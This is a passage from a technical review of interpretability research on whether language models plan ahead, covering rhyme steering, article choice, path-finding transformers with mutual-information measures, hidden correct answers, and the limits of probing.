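An appendix to *What's the plan?* contains the most direct test of whether open models represent particular rhyming words. The researchers generated first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the next rhyme, and kept only those for which the model chose that word at least 80 per cent of the time. From the few that remained, they computed a steering vector pointing from one word to the other. They added it at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 versions of the second line.

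Because both words rhyme with "tight", steering should have little effect on a model that stores only the rhyme. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering with whole rhyme families did. The researchers say that similar experiments also had little effect, and suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

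The larger model's response suggests that its newline carries something more specific than a sound, though perhaps not a word. First lines that lead to "night" probably tend to be about darkness, and those that lead to "light" about brightness. A vector computed from them could make one word more likely by changing the subject of the second line. The test also pushes the model towards one word at a time, so it cannot show whether the unsteered model held both words. Finding separate directions for "night" and "light" and suppressing each in turn, as in the Claude experiment, would be more informative.

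### Planning one word ahead with "a" and "an"

English articles offer a simpler test, because a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen use them to apply a causal definition of latent planning with two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a planned token or concept t that

1. causes the model to output t at some position n + k, with k > 1 (forward planning), and
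2. causes the model to output a context that licenses t (backward planning).

The second condition excludes many cases, such as a model completing "The capital of Texas". The model may already represent "Austin" at that point, and removing the representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is, so the representation has not affected the words in between.

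In their main task, Hanna and Ameisen had models from the Qwen-3 family continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, most of which call for "a". All the models were good at producing "a", but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never produced "an". Performance on "an" improved steadily with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of these cases right.

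The researchers then looked for transcoder features that represent the noun before the model has written the article. In the accountant example, the 14-billion-parameter model has such features, and they activate other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a", even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", which the models could get right by always using the more common article.

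A simpler explanation could be that the direction for "accountant" promotes "an" directly, as if the two words were a single unit. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features. They found similar features in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" before "1". Here the smaller models could work out the number but still chose the wrong verb, producing "there are 1 dog".

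*What's the plan?* extends this kind of test to all 23 of its models. The researchers asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and steered the models from one noun towards the other. The articles changed too. In a smaller experiment, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after four out of seven were lost. With steering towards "1", it began its answer with "is" 93 per cent of the time and gave the number as "1" 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead wrote "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1". The wrong verb alone therefore did not produce the wrong number, which suggests that steering changed a representation of the answer. This question was one of the best cases, and steering rarely changed the number in the others.

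In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, the newest study of articles, Kim and Lee (2026) explain how a noun's sound affects the choice between "a" and "an" in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first found a single direction, d, that separates tokens beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, yet it correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

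Next, they adapted the Future Lens method to predict the noun from the activation at which the model chooses the article. In late layers, the correct noun was among the top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. The method learns a matrix W that maps this activation to the one from which the model predicts the noun. Kim and Lee used it in reverse to carry the sound direction back to the article's position:

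s = Wᵀd / ‖Wᵀd‖.

They then replaced the part of the activation h that lies along s:

h → h − (h·s)s + αs,

where α is the average value for sentences with the other article. At the best layers, this flipped between 84 and 90 per cent of the model's choices.

Qwen-3 models of similar size did poorly on "an", but this doesn't contradict Kim and Lee's result. Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia sentences in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the following word, so their result describes how models choose the article when they succeed. Hanna and Ameisen also measured how often models succeed.

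Kim and Lee changed a sound that thousands of nouns share, a constraint like "-ight", whereas Hanna and Ameisen changed features for a particular noun. The question experiments in *What's the plan?* also steered towards a particular noun. These last two sets of experiments therefore provide evidence of specific planned words, but only for one word at a time. Neither tested whether a model also represents "bookkeeper" while it prepares to write "an accountant".

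One of Hanna and Ameisen's additional experiments comes close to testing for contingent plans. They forced models to write the wrong article for the intended noun, then let them continue. The best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". When they wrote something else, they might have had a noun ready for the forced article, or they might have searched for one only after seeing it. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether features for the replacement noun were active before the article, and whether suppressing them there made the replacement less likely.

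### Couplets in Qwen-3

Planning a whole line is harder than planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. Its feature circuits suggest that it begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break direct attention back to the end of the first line. This attention carries forward features for the rhyme, which then make a suitable word more likely.

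Most of these features represent sounds rather than words. To rhyme with "stayed", for example, the model uses separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added strengthened rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, or 60 per cent if matching the vowel alone counted. This meets the first condition for planning, and the planned concept is a sound.

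For the second condition, they compared the second line a model wrote under steering with the one it wrote without steering. They removed the last word from each line and had the steered model supply it. If the steered model had written towards the new rhyme, its own line should have led to that rhyme more often. Both lines led to it about equally often, so steering had changed the wording but had not clearly made the new rhyme easier to reach.

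The 14-billion-parameter model occasionally used features for a specific word, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued children's stories, the word often appeared, but only a few continuations were coherent and built a suitable phrase around it. That share grew with model size. These models therefore do some planning for specific words, but only over short phrases and in a small minority of couplets. The researchers did not test whether features for two competing words were active together.

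### Mixed results in Gemma 2 2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a strict test for planning to Gemma 2 2B, a small model for which researchers have published many feature dictionaries. A feature counts as planning for a later token only if that token is among the vocabulary items the feature promotes most. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned token, and remove the planned token from the output.

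The researchers gave the model the carrot couplet from the Claude study, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They checked each prediction leading up to "habit" and found no features that passed the test. Some features represented sounds and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab", but the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers concluded that the model improvised. But a feature for a sound alone may fail this test because it does not have to promote "habit" strongly, so the model could still have carried the rhyme forward as a constraint.

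The researchers also applied the same test to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. The base version, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

In one of its failures, the base model had features for two candidates at once. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Some features promoted "2", which appears in the correct formula, and others promoted a minus sign. The model wrote an incorrect formula containing a minus sign, but it wrote the correct one when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. The researchers describe these as competing plans.

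This is the closest parallel to "rabbit" and "habit" in an open language model, but it is a single case with very common symbols. In the instruction-tuned version, the researchers trace the earliest "2" feature to the word "find" in the prompt, at the first layer. The prompt appears to name the tetrahedral number only after that word, and an activation cannot depend on later tokens, so the feature at that position cannot be a plan for this formula. The later "2" features might still be part of one, but sharing a label with the earliest feature makes the case look stronger than it is.

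In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. He uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that attention heads sustain and no later layer corrects. "Early" means in an early layer, which may be only moments before the word appears. He tried six standard methods of redirecting a rhyme, including steering with average differences and replacing whole activations, and none made the target word the model's top prediction.

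Transcoder features worked better. In a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about", Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and added one for "around". The probability of "around" as the next word rose from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457, but only when he intervened at the last token of the prompt. The new rhyme reached a probability of 0.1 in only nine of the 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme.

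The contrast with the six failed methods is also weaker than it seems, because two differences between the tests favour the transcoder, as Jacopin acknowledges. He measured any rise in probability for the transcoder features but counted only changes to the top prediction for the failed methods. The failed methods also added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one.

The paper originally described the last prompt token as the planning site, but Jacopin corrected this in a July 2026 revision. The poem stopped immediately before the missing rhyme, so he had intervened where the model was about to produce it. A feature that promotes "around" can raise the probability of "around" at that point even if the model has not planned the rhyme. The same intervention at the newline had no effect.

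His later study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tests this on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also usually had their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller. To test for planning over a whole line, Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline and steered there while the model wrote the next line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme stayed the same. He also replaced the entire newline activation at every layer with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. This result does not depend on finding the right features, so it is good evidence that the newline does not control the rhyme in these small models.

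Neither study measures a set of candidates. Jacopin suppressed a whole rhyme family and added one word he chose. To test whether a commitment can be reversed, he added a contradictory feature in the last layers, at up to twice the strength, and could not redirect the output. That might mean the model drops its alternatives after committing, but he did not look for any before it committed. He also notes that transformers may tend to preserve signals that are already strong.

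### Why the conclusions differ

The researchers do not all mean the same thing by planning, and they intervened in different places.

| Study | What counts as evidence of planning | Where the researchers intervened | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | An early representation of some property of a later word, and wording that leads to it | The best layer and position for each model | One rhyme family or answer for another; in one test, "night" for "light" |
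| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation that causes a specific later token or concept, and a context that suits it | Before the article; at the end of the first line | Features for one noun; one rhyme sound for another |
| Ma and Rui | A position where a patch redirects the rhyme | The last word and the newline, layer by layer | One rhyme word's activation for another's |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | A feature for the exact later token that also changes the next token and the path to it | Wherever such features are active | Features for one token |
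| Jacopin | An effect at the newline on a rhyme several words later | Every position in the prompt, including the newline | One rhyme family for a word from another |

*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning universal because its definition requires only properties of the later word, and because it intervenes at whichever position works best. In most models, that includes the last word of the first line, where an intervention may mainly change which word the model has to rhyme with. If we require an effect at the newline, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B have positive results for couplets.

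The two tests of backward planning also differ. *What's the plan?* removes both the first line and the steering, so only the remaining words can indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the steering on while they compare the two lines. Their test may miss weak backward planning, because the steering already pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme and could hide a small contribution from the wording.

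A positive result on the first test, however, need not mean that the model planned the whole line. If the line so far ends in "in the", a model may well supply "night" even when nothing earlier in the line prepared for it. A model could pass by preparing for the rhyme only over the last few words, which is consistent with both Hanna and Ameisen's features for short phrases and the heads in Gemma 2 9B that act mostly near the end of the line. The open models most plausibly carry a rhyme sound forward, or retrieve it when they need it, and select a word late.

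Larger open models might behave more like Claude. The effect of steering between "night" and "light" was more than twice as large in Gemma 3 27B as in Gemma 2 9B, and Hanna and Ameisen found that features for specific words were more common in larger models. But size is not the only factor, because Llama 3.1 70B did not use the newline at all in Ma and Rui's experiments. Gemma 3 27B is the best open model for repeating the "rabbit" and "habit" experiment, since its newline affects the rhyme and seems to carry some information about the word.

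## Do hidden states carry correct answers that the model does not give?

A couplet has many acceptable endings, so it is hard to say which words a model should represent if it plans for more than one ending. When a task has exactly two correct answers, researchers can check whether the model's activations also contain the one it does not give. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, using small transformers they had trained to find paths through a graph. The study, first posted in September 2025 as *Internal Planning in Language Models*, is the source of the term "branch-aware".

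### Two correct paths and a decoy

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In this task every node has a number, the start is always node 1 and the goal is always node 2. The prompt lists the edges in random order, and the model has to write a path from the start to the goal. A simplified prompt might be

11 2, 1 21, 14 7, 5 11, 16 9, 1 14, 7 2, 21 16, 1 5:

Both "1 5 11 2" and "1 14 7 2" are correct answers. The path "1 21 16 9" is a decoy that has the same start and length as the correct paths but ends at node 9 instead of the goal. The three paths share no intermediate nodes. If the model answers "1 5 11 2", the researchers look for traces of the other correct answer, "1 14 7 2", in the activations from before the model answered.

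The model has to look ahead to do this well. Nodes 5, 14 and 21 all connect to the start, and the model must pick one of them first, without writing any reasoning. Nothing in the edge "1 21" shows that it leads nowhere.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built a short version of the task, with two intermediate nodes on each path, and a long version with four. They added side branches as distractions and shuffled the node numbers so that a node's place in the graph could not be inferred from its number. The models had the architecture of GPT-3 Small, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and learned each version from 16 million examples. Some were trained with ordinary next-token prediction and others with multi-token prediction, which adds an output during training to predict the token after the next one. This should make a model more likely to prepare for later tokens.

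### Measuring what the activations have in common with a path

On a typical short-path prompt, the first 11 layers produce about 590,000 numbers. Statistical dependence is very hard to estimate reliably between objects of that size, so the researchers compressed the activations with a vector-quantized autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations into a short vector and replaces this with the closest of 256 learned vectors. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations from that learned vector, whose position in the list of 256 serves as the code for the whole prompt. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the learned vectors distinct, and it uses no information about which paths are correct. A separate autoencoder turns each short path into one of 512 codes.

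The researchers then estimated the mutual information between the codes, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. Here p(a, b) is the share of prompts in which a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate shares. The result is in bits, and it is zero if the variables are independent.

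Suppose there were only two activation codes, the unused correct path always went through node 5 or node 9, and the decoy always went through node 6 or node 12. The counts for 100 prompts might look like this:

| Activation code | Unused path: node 5 | Unused path: node 9 | Decoy: node 6 | Decoy: node 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

If the codes and nodes were independent, every count would be 25. For the unused path, the mutual information is

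2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = 0.278 bits,

where a full bit would identify the node with certainty. The same calculation for the decoy gives 0.029 bits. The activations therefore carry 9.6 times as much information about the unused path as about the decoy.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report this ratio for the real codes:

ratio = I(activations; unused correct path) / I(activations; decoy).

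They calculated it only on prompts that the model solved.

| Training objective | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token prediction | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, which the researchers interpret as branch awareness. The prompt lists the decoy's edges too, so the decoy rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the activations just contain a copy of the prompt.

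The researchers also conclude that branch information weakens as paths get longer, but they measured it differently in the two versions. There are too many long paths to give each a useful code, so for those they measured the information about each intermediate node separately and averaged the results. They also used only every third layer and left out the commas. These changes could explain part of the fall from 7.60 to 1.45. The node-by-node measure cannot show whether the network links the four nodes into one path.

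In both versions, the more accurate model had the higher ratio. This fits the researchers' suggestion that a model that solves the task more reliably keeps more information about alternatives. However, the pattern is based on only two comparisons, and the accuracies on short paths are within each other's margin of error. Across all their experiments, the researchers found no consistent difference between the two training objectives.

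### How far ahead the models prepare

The same study measured the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the computation on the prompt is informative about later tokens. For each token in the answer, the researchers compressed the final-layer activation that produces it and estimated the mutual information between the compressed activation and the prompt's code. They divided every value by the largest in the comparison because the absolute values depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards.

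In sequences from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine the next token, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth token. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline. In the path task, the information did not fade this way. On short paths, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, even though the model writes the first earlier.

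Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal. In the example, a backward search would start with nodes 11 and 7, the only ones connected to node 2, and trace both back to the start. This kind of search could lead a network to represent both correct paths for a while, even if it doesn't use one of them after choosing. The activations cover almost the whole depth of the network, so the ratio cannot distinguish alternatives that stay available until the answer from ones that disappear midway.

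### Other ways to get a high ratio

According to the study's appendix, the researchers never attached side branches to the goal, so only the correct paths, not the decoys, have edges that contain "2". A network could pick out nodes 11 and 7 by finding those edges, without tracing either path to the start. It would then have information about the unused path but not about the decoy.

This could explain the long-path results. Suppose the activations contain 2.8 times as much information about the node next to the goal as about a decoy node, and only as much about each of the other three nodes as about a decoy. The average ratio would then be (2.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.45, which is the ratio for next-token prediction. A better decoy would include a node that connects to the goal but not to the start. The model could then tell the decoy from a correct path only by following several edges.

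The model's choice of path could also raise the ratio. Choosing between two paths can create a correlation between them, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that the paths are uncorrelated because they share no nodes. For example, a network might always take the path whose first intermediate node has the lower number, and represent only that path. If it chooses a path through node 20, the unused path must start with a node between 21 and 28, while the decoy could start with almost any node. With 26 equally likely numbers, the chosen node carries about 0.44 bits of information about the first node of the unused path and 0.06 bits about that of the decoy. The ratio is 7.6, even though the network does not represent the unused path.

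That rule is invented, and its match with the published 7.60 is a coincidence, but the rule shows that a large ratio does not require a representation of the alternative. Ruling out this explanation would require measuring how much information about the unused path remains once the chosen path is known.

A ratio also doesn't show how much information there is. Values of 0.076 and 0.01 bits would give 7.60, and so would values ten times as large. A choice among 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, but specifying one of the 650 possible pairs of intermediate nodes on a short path takes 9.3 bits. The code for a single prompt therefore cannot identify even one path, let alone two. The result describes a tendency across the dataset, and the researchers say their method gives insights on average rather than for individual prompts. Someone monitoring a coding agent would need to know what the agent's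 activations contain in the current run.

### How models choose among correct answers

Language models often choose between correct answers in systematic ways. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) tested four open models, including reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b, on puzzles for which they knew every solution. In one kind of puzzle, five items each take a different one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six solutions. With six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58 to 72 per cent of the models' valid answers, compared with about 26 per cent if they had chosen uniformly at random.

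Hou and Tang could often predict the favourite solution by assuming that the model searches in a fixed order and reports the first solution it finds. The assumed search starts with the item that has the fewest possible values and tries those values in the order the prompt lists them. When they reversed the order of the values, the solution that this search would now reach first gained 42 to 49 percentage points in the three models they tested. They present the search as a description of behaviour and make no claim about the models' internal computation. Still, a choice that depends on order or labels could create a correlation between the chosen path and the unused one.

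The models could also find the solutions they rarely gave. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out every solution except one, the models found the remaining solution in 95 to 100 per cent of cases on average, including solutions they gave only 4 to 10 per cent of the time without the extra facts. On a second set of puzzles in ordinary language, the models succeeded less often overall, but about as often with the solutions they favoured as with the others.

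A model could pass this test without having represented the rarer solution beforehand, because the added facts make the puzzle easier and the model can solve it again from the beginning, as a replanner would. But the added facts also work like a condition that selects a branch, so the puzzles would be a useful test for contingent plans if the deciding fact came after the puzzle. Researchers could then check whether the activations over the puzzle already contained the solution that each fact selects, and whether removing one solution disrupted the answer only when the fact that selects it appeared.

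### Why not use a probe?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer mutual information to probing because a probe can learn to solve the task itself. All the edges are in the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could find the unused path even if the model never did. Their autoencoders learn only to reconstruct their inputs.

They also argue that a probe's score depends too much on how variable its target is. Suppose X takes one of ten values with equal probability. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that predicts Y₁ from X makes no errors, while one that predicts Y₂ makes many, even though X contains no information about Y₁ and 1.66 bits about Y₂. Changing a target's units can also distort some probe-based measures. In one of their examples, multiplying the target by a constant a multiplies the measured information by a², although the true mutual information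 stays the same.

Probes trained on the grammar task gave results that were hard to interpret. Two-layer networks given all the activations from the prompt predicted the next token well above chance, but did little better than chance on any later token.

A simpler solution to the problem with variable targets is to compare each probe with a baseline that ignores the activations. A baseline that always answers 0 would also be perfect on Y₁, so the probe would show no advantage there. Ma and Rui used such a baseline when they decoded rhymes. The stronger argument for mutual information is that the autoencoder never learns what a correct path is.

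A weakness of the autoencoders is that they keep whatever helps them reconstruct the activations, which need not be what the model uses to produce its answer. The prompt can be recovered from the earliest layers, so the complete activations determine both the unused path and the decoy, and without compression the ratio would be close to 1. A ratio above 1 means that the unused path leaves a stronger trace than the decoy in what the autoencoder keeps.

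Sion distinguishes several reasons why a hidden state might reveal valid alternatives. The state might encode relations in the environment, such as which nodes are connected, or the network might have computed where each alternative leads. The decoder might also have learned to reconstruct the alternatives by itself. Sion's controlled test of unchosen paths in Gemma 4, described in the next section, addresses this last possibility. The path study's comparison with a decoy makes it less likely that the hidden state merely copies the connections, but it cannot show that the network followed both paths to the goal.

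The study also does not include an intervention. One option would be to force the model to start on the path it would not have chosen, in the example by writing "1 14" and letting the model continue. If it correctly continued with "7 2", it could have used a stored path or searched the edges again. If removing information about node 7 from the prompt's late-layer activations disrupted this continuation but left "1 5 11 2" intact, that would be evidence that the model had stored the alternative and could use it.

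### Larger models and written reasoning

The path models are small and were trained on exactly this task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. Later studies have examined how far ahead larger models prepare, which is related to branch awareness but does not measure it.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on activations from Qwen3-32B while it wrote out its reasoning on 12 kinds of task. They also studied a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about these tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.51 when the model had one digit left to count. Once it had counted that digit, the probability rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

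On questions that relied more on general knowledge, the earliest activations predicted the answer to some extent, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan.

Some apparent signs of long-range planning had a simpler explanation. In the digit task, early activations predicted how long the reasoning would be, but that length depended mostly on the number of digits in the prompt. The predictions were poor when the task was to determine whether two nodes of a graph lay on the same cycle, where input length did not indicate how long the reasoning would be.

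These results make a complete early plan for the answer unlikely in the harder tasks, but they do not rule out a contingent plan. A model with one digit left to count could already represent "odd if the last digit matches, even if it does not". A probe for the final answer would still be right only half the time, because the model has not yet determined whether the last digit matches. To detect the plan, researchers would have to look for both answers and the condition each depends on.

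Written reasoning may also remove much of the need for such plans. In the path task, the model must choose the first node correctly without intermediate steps, whereas a reasoning model can try one path in writing and turn back. *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (2026) describes a method that runs a model on each possible next step before choosing one. On an artificial path task, a probe predicted the target node much better from the activation after the correct step than from the activation before the choice. Part of this gain may come from the step itself, since knowing the correct step narrows down the target. Still, the result suggests that this model works out much of what follows from a step only after processing it. Models that reason in continuous vectors, which a later section discusses, may be able to search several branches in parallel.

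### Correct answers behind wrong ones

A model's activations can also contain a correct answer when its output is wrong. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which an internal measure shows perfect knowledge of an answer that the model is very unlikely to produce even once in repeated attempts. Here the alternative to the model's output is the correct answer rather than a second valid option.

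In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such answers in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked factual questions and examined cases where the model did not favour the first token of the correct answer. They tested whether this token was easier to decode from the middle layers than up to eight decoys, all answers to other questions of the same type. A trained probe ranked the correct token above all the decoys in 27 to 31 per cent of these failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10 to 15 per cent, roughly the rate expected from guessing among nine options. Two other decoding methods gave similar or somewhat higher rates, but all three agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of the failures.

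Unlike the path study, this one includes interventions. Whether the model selects the correct token a depends on its margin over the strongest competitor b,

M = z(a) − z(b),

where z is the score that the model gives a token just before it computes probabilities. Ruscio and Thompson changed the final activation h along the direction u that supports the correct token:

h → h + (T − h·u) u,

with T set to the typical level in questions that the model answered correctly. The correct token then came first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, compared with less than 1 per cent after a random change of the same size. This shows that too little support at the final step is enough to explain most of the failures. It does not show that the answer was waiting in the activations, because the researchers supplied the correct direction themselves. The change actually worked slightly less often in cases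 where the answer had been decodable.

Another intervention better tests whether models use what researchers can decode. Ruscio and Thompson removed the correct token's direction from the activation at the middle layer where that token was easiest to read. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The decodable answer therefore seems to have influenced the output even though the model gave a different one, but the researchers say their selection of cases for this test still needs checking.

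These experiments concern only the first token of each answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the change to the final activation during generation, the models usually began correctly, but only 31 to 38 per cent of the full answers were right. Decoding the first token is therefore weak evidence that the network already encodes the rest of the answer, even when that token affects the output.

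## Could a probe work out the alternatives by itself?

A coding agent's tests have failed, and it has four possible next steps: revert the change, fix it, skip the failing test, or ask the user. Its instructions forbid skipping tests and interrupting the user, and the agent reverts the change. Researchers have recorded thousands of such sessions, with the forbidden pair varying between sessions, and they train a probe on the activations to predict the allowed action that the agent did not take. For this session, the probe outputs "fix". The agent may have represented fixing as an option, but the probe could also have computed the answer by eliminating the two forbidden actions and the one the agent took.

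The probe could be detecting the instructions, which the activations encode whether or not the agent ever weighed both actions. It could also be inferring the alternative from the choice, if "fix" is usually the other option when an agent reverts. Or it could be working by elimination. With four possible actions and no information about the session, a probe is right a quarter of the time. If the activations reveal only that the agent will revert, three candidates remain and the accuracy is one third. If they reveal only the two forbidden actions, the accuracy is one half. If they reveal both the choice and the forbidden actions, only "fix" remains and the probe is always right.

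This takes no sophistication. Let allowed(c) be 1 if the instructions permit action c and 0 otherwise, and let chosen(c) be 1 if the agent is about to take it. The score

score(c) = allowed(c) − chosen(c)

is 1 for "fix" and 0 for the other three. If the activation encodes these values along separate directions, the score is a linear function of the activation, so even the simplest kind of probe can learn it. The agent only has to encode its instructions and its choice, as almost any competent agent would.

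### What the usual controls catch

Researchers worried about what probes learn by themselves long before anyone looked for unchosen branches. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

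selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task but only 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26. The probe with the hidden layer could have memorised nearly any labelling, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

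*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task, which a pure memoriser solves best. When the target is an unchosen alternative, a more serious problem is that even a highly selective probe can identify it by elimination, which is a general rule and involves no memorising.

A text-only baseline is a better check on whether the probe is reading the prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, compares its probes with a classifier given only the words of the input. The probes beat this classifier only modestly before the model had written any reasoning, but by a wide margin afterwards. Without the baseline, the early probe results might have suggested that the model had already decided. But this kind of baseline only rules out what the text classifier can compute, and a classifier that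 weighs individual words cannot follow a path through a graph.

Networks also encode information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present in these encoders' representations of new sentences about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as well as in encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with, since accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent when training began from random vectors. In an artificial task, the researchers randomly inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings. The letter did not affect the answer, but a probe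 detected it well above chance.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers can remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier with weights W to predict a property, then projected each activation h onto the space that the classifier cannot see:

h → Ph, where WP = 0.

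They repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words, and compared that with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent, while removing random directions cut it to 56 per cent. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at all. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing the information lowered accuracy by less than one point. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much BERT depended on the property. Similarly, Ma and Rui could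 decode the newline rhymes but mostly could not change them by patching.

The comparison with random directions matters because the method can be destructive. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 directions, and removing that many random directions was enough to bring accuracy down to 12 per cent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated projections with methods meant to remove the target property more precisely.

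Even a precise removal could mislead in the coding example. The probe's score for each action contains the term chosen(c), so deleting the directions it uses would also delete information about what the agent has chosen. The agent's behaviour would then change even if it had never considered fixing the code. Elazar and colleagues control for this side effect by explicitly giving the removed property back to the model, retraining the layers that follow, and checking whether performance recovers. For an unchosen action, a test in which elimination cannot work would be better.

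### Looking for the path not taken

Sion's *Before the Choice* presents such a test, developed after two earlier attempts went wrong. Sion asked whether a language model's activations contain the continuation of a branch the model is about to reject. The question came from recordings of rats at a junction. Before a rat moved, activity in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, represented positions along one route and then another.

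Each prompt describes a small graph with two opening actions, A and B. In a simplified example, A leads through K7, P2 and R4 to a state with a reward of 9, while B leads through M3, T8 and D5 to a state with a reward of 2. The model has to answer with only the letter of the better action, here A. The probe has to pick out the second state on the branch the model did not choose, here T8, from the six intermediate states.

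The original target was the last state on the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot graphs, this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without any information about the path. Sion therefore moved the target to the middle of the branch before recording any activations.

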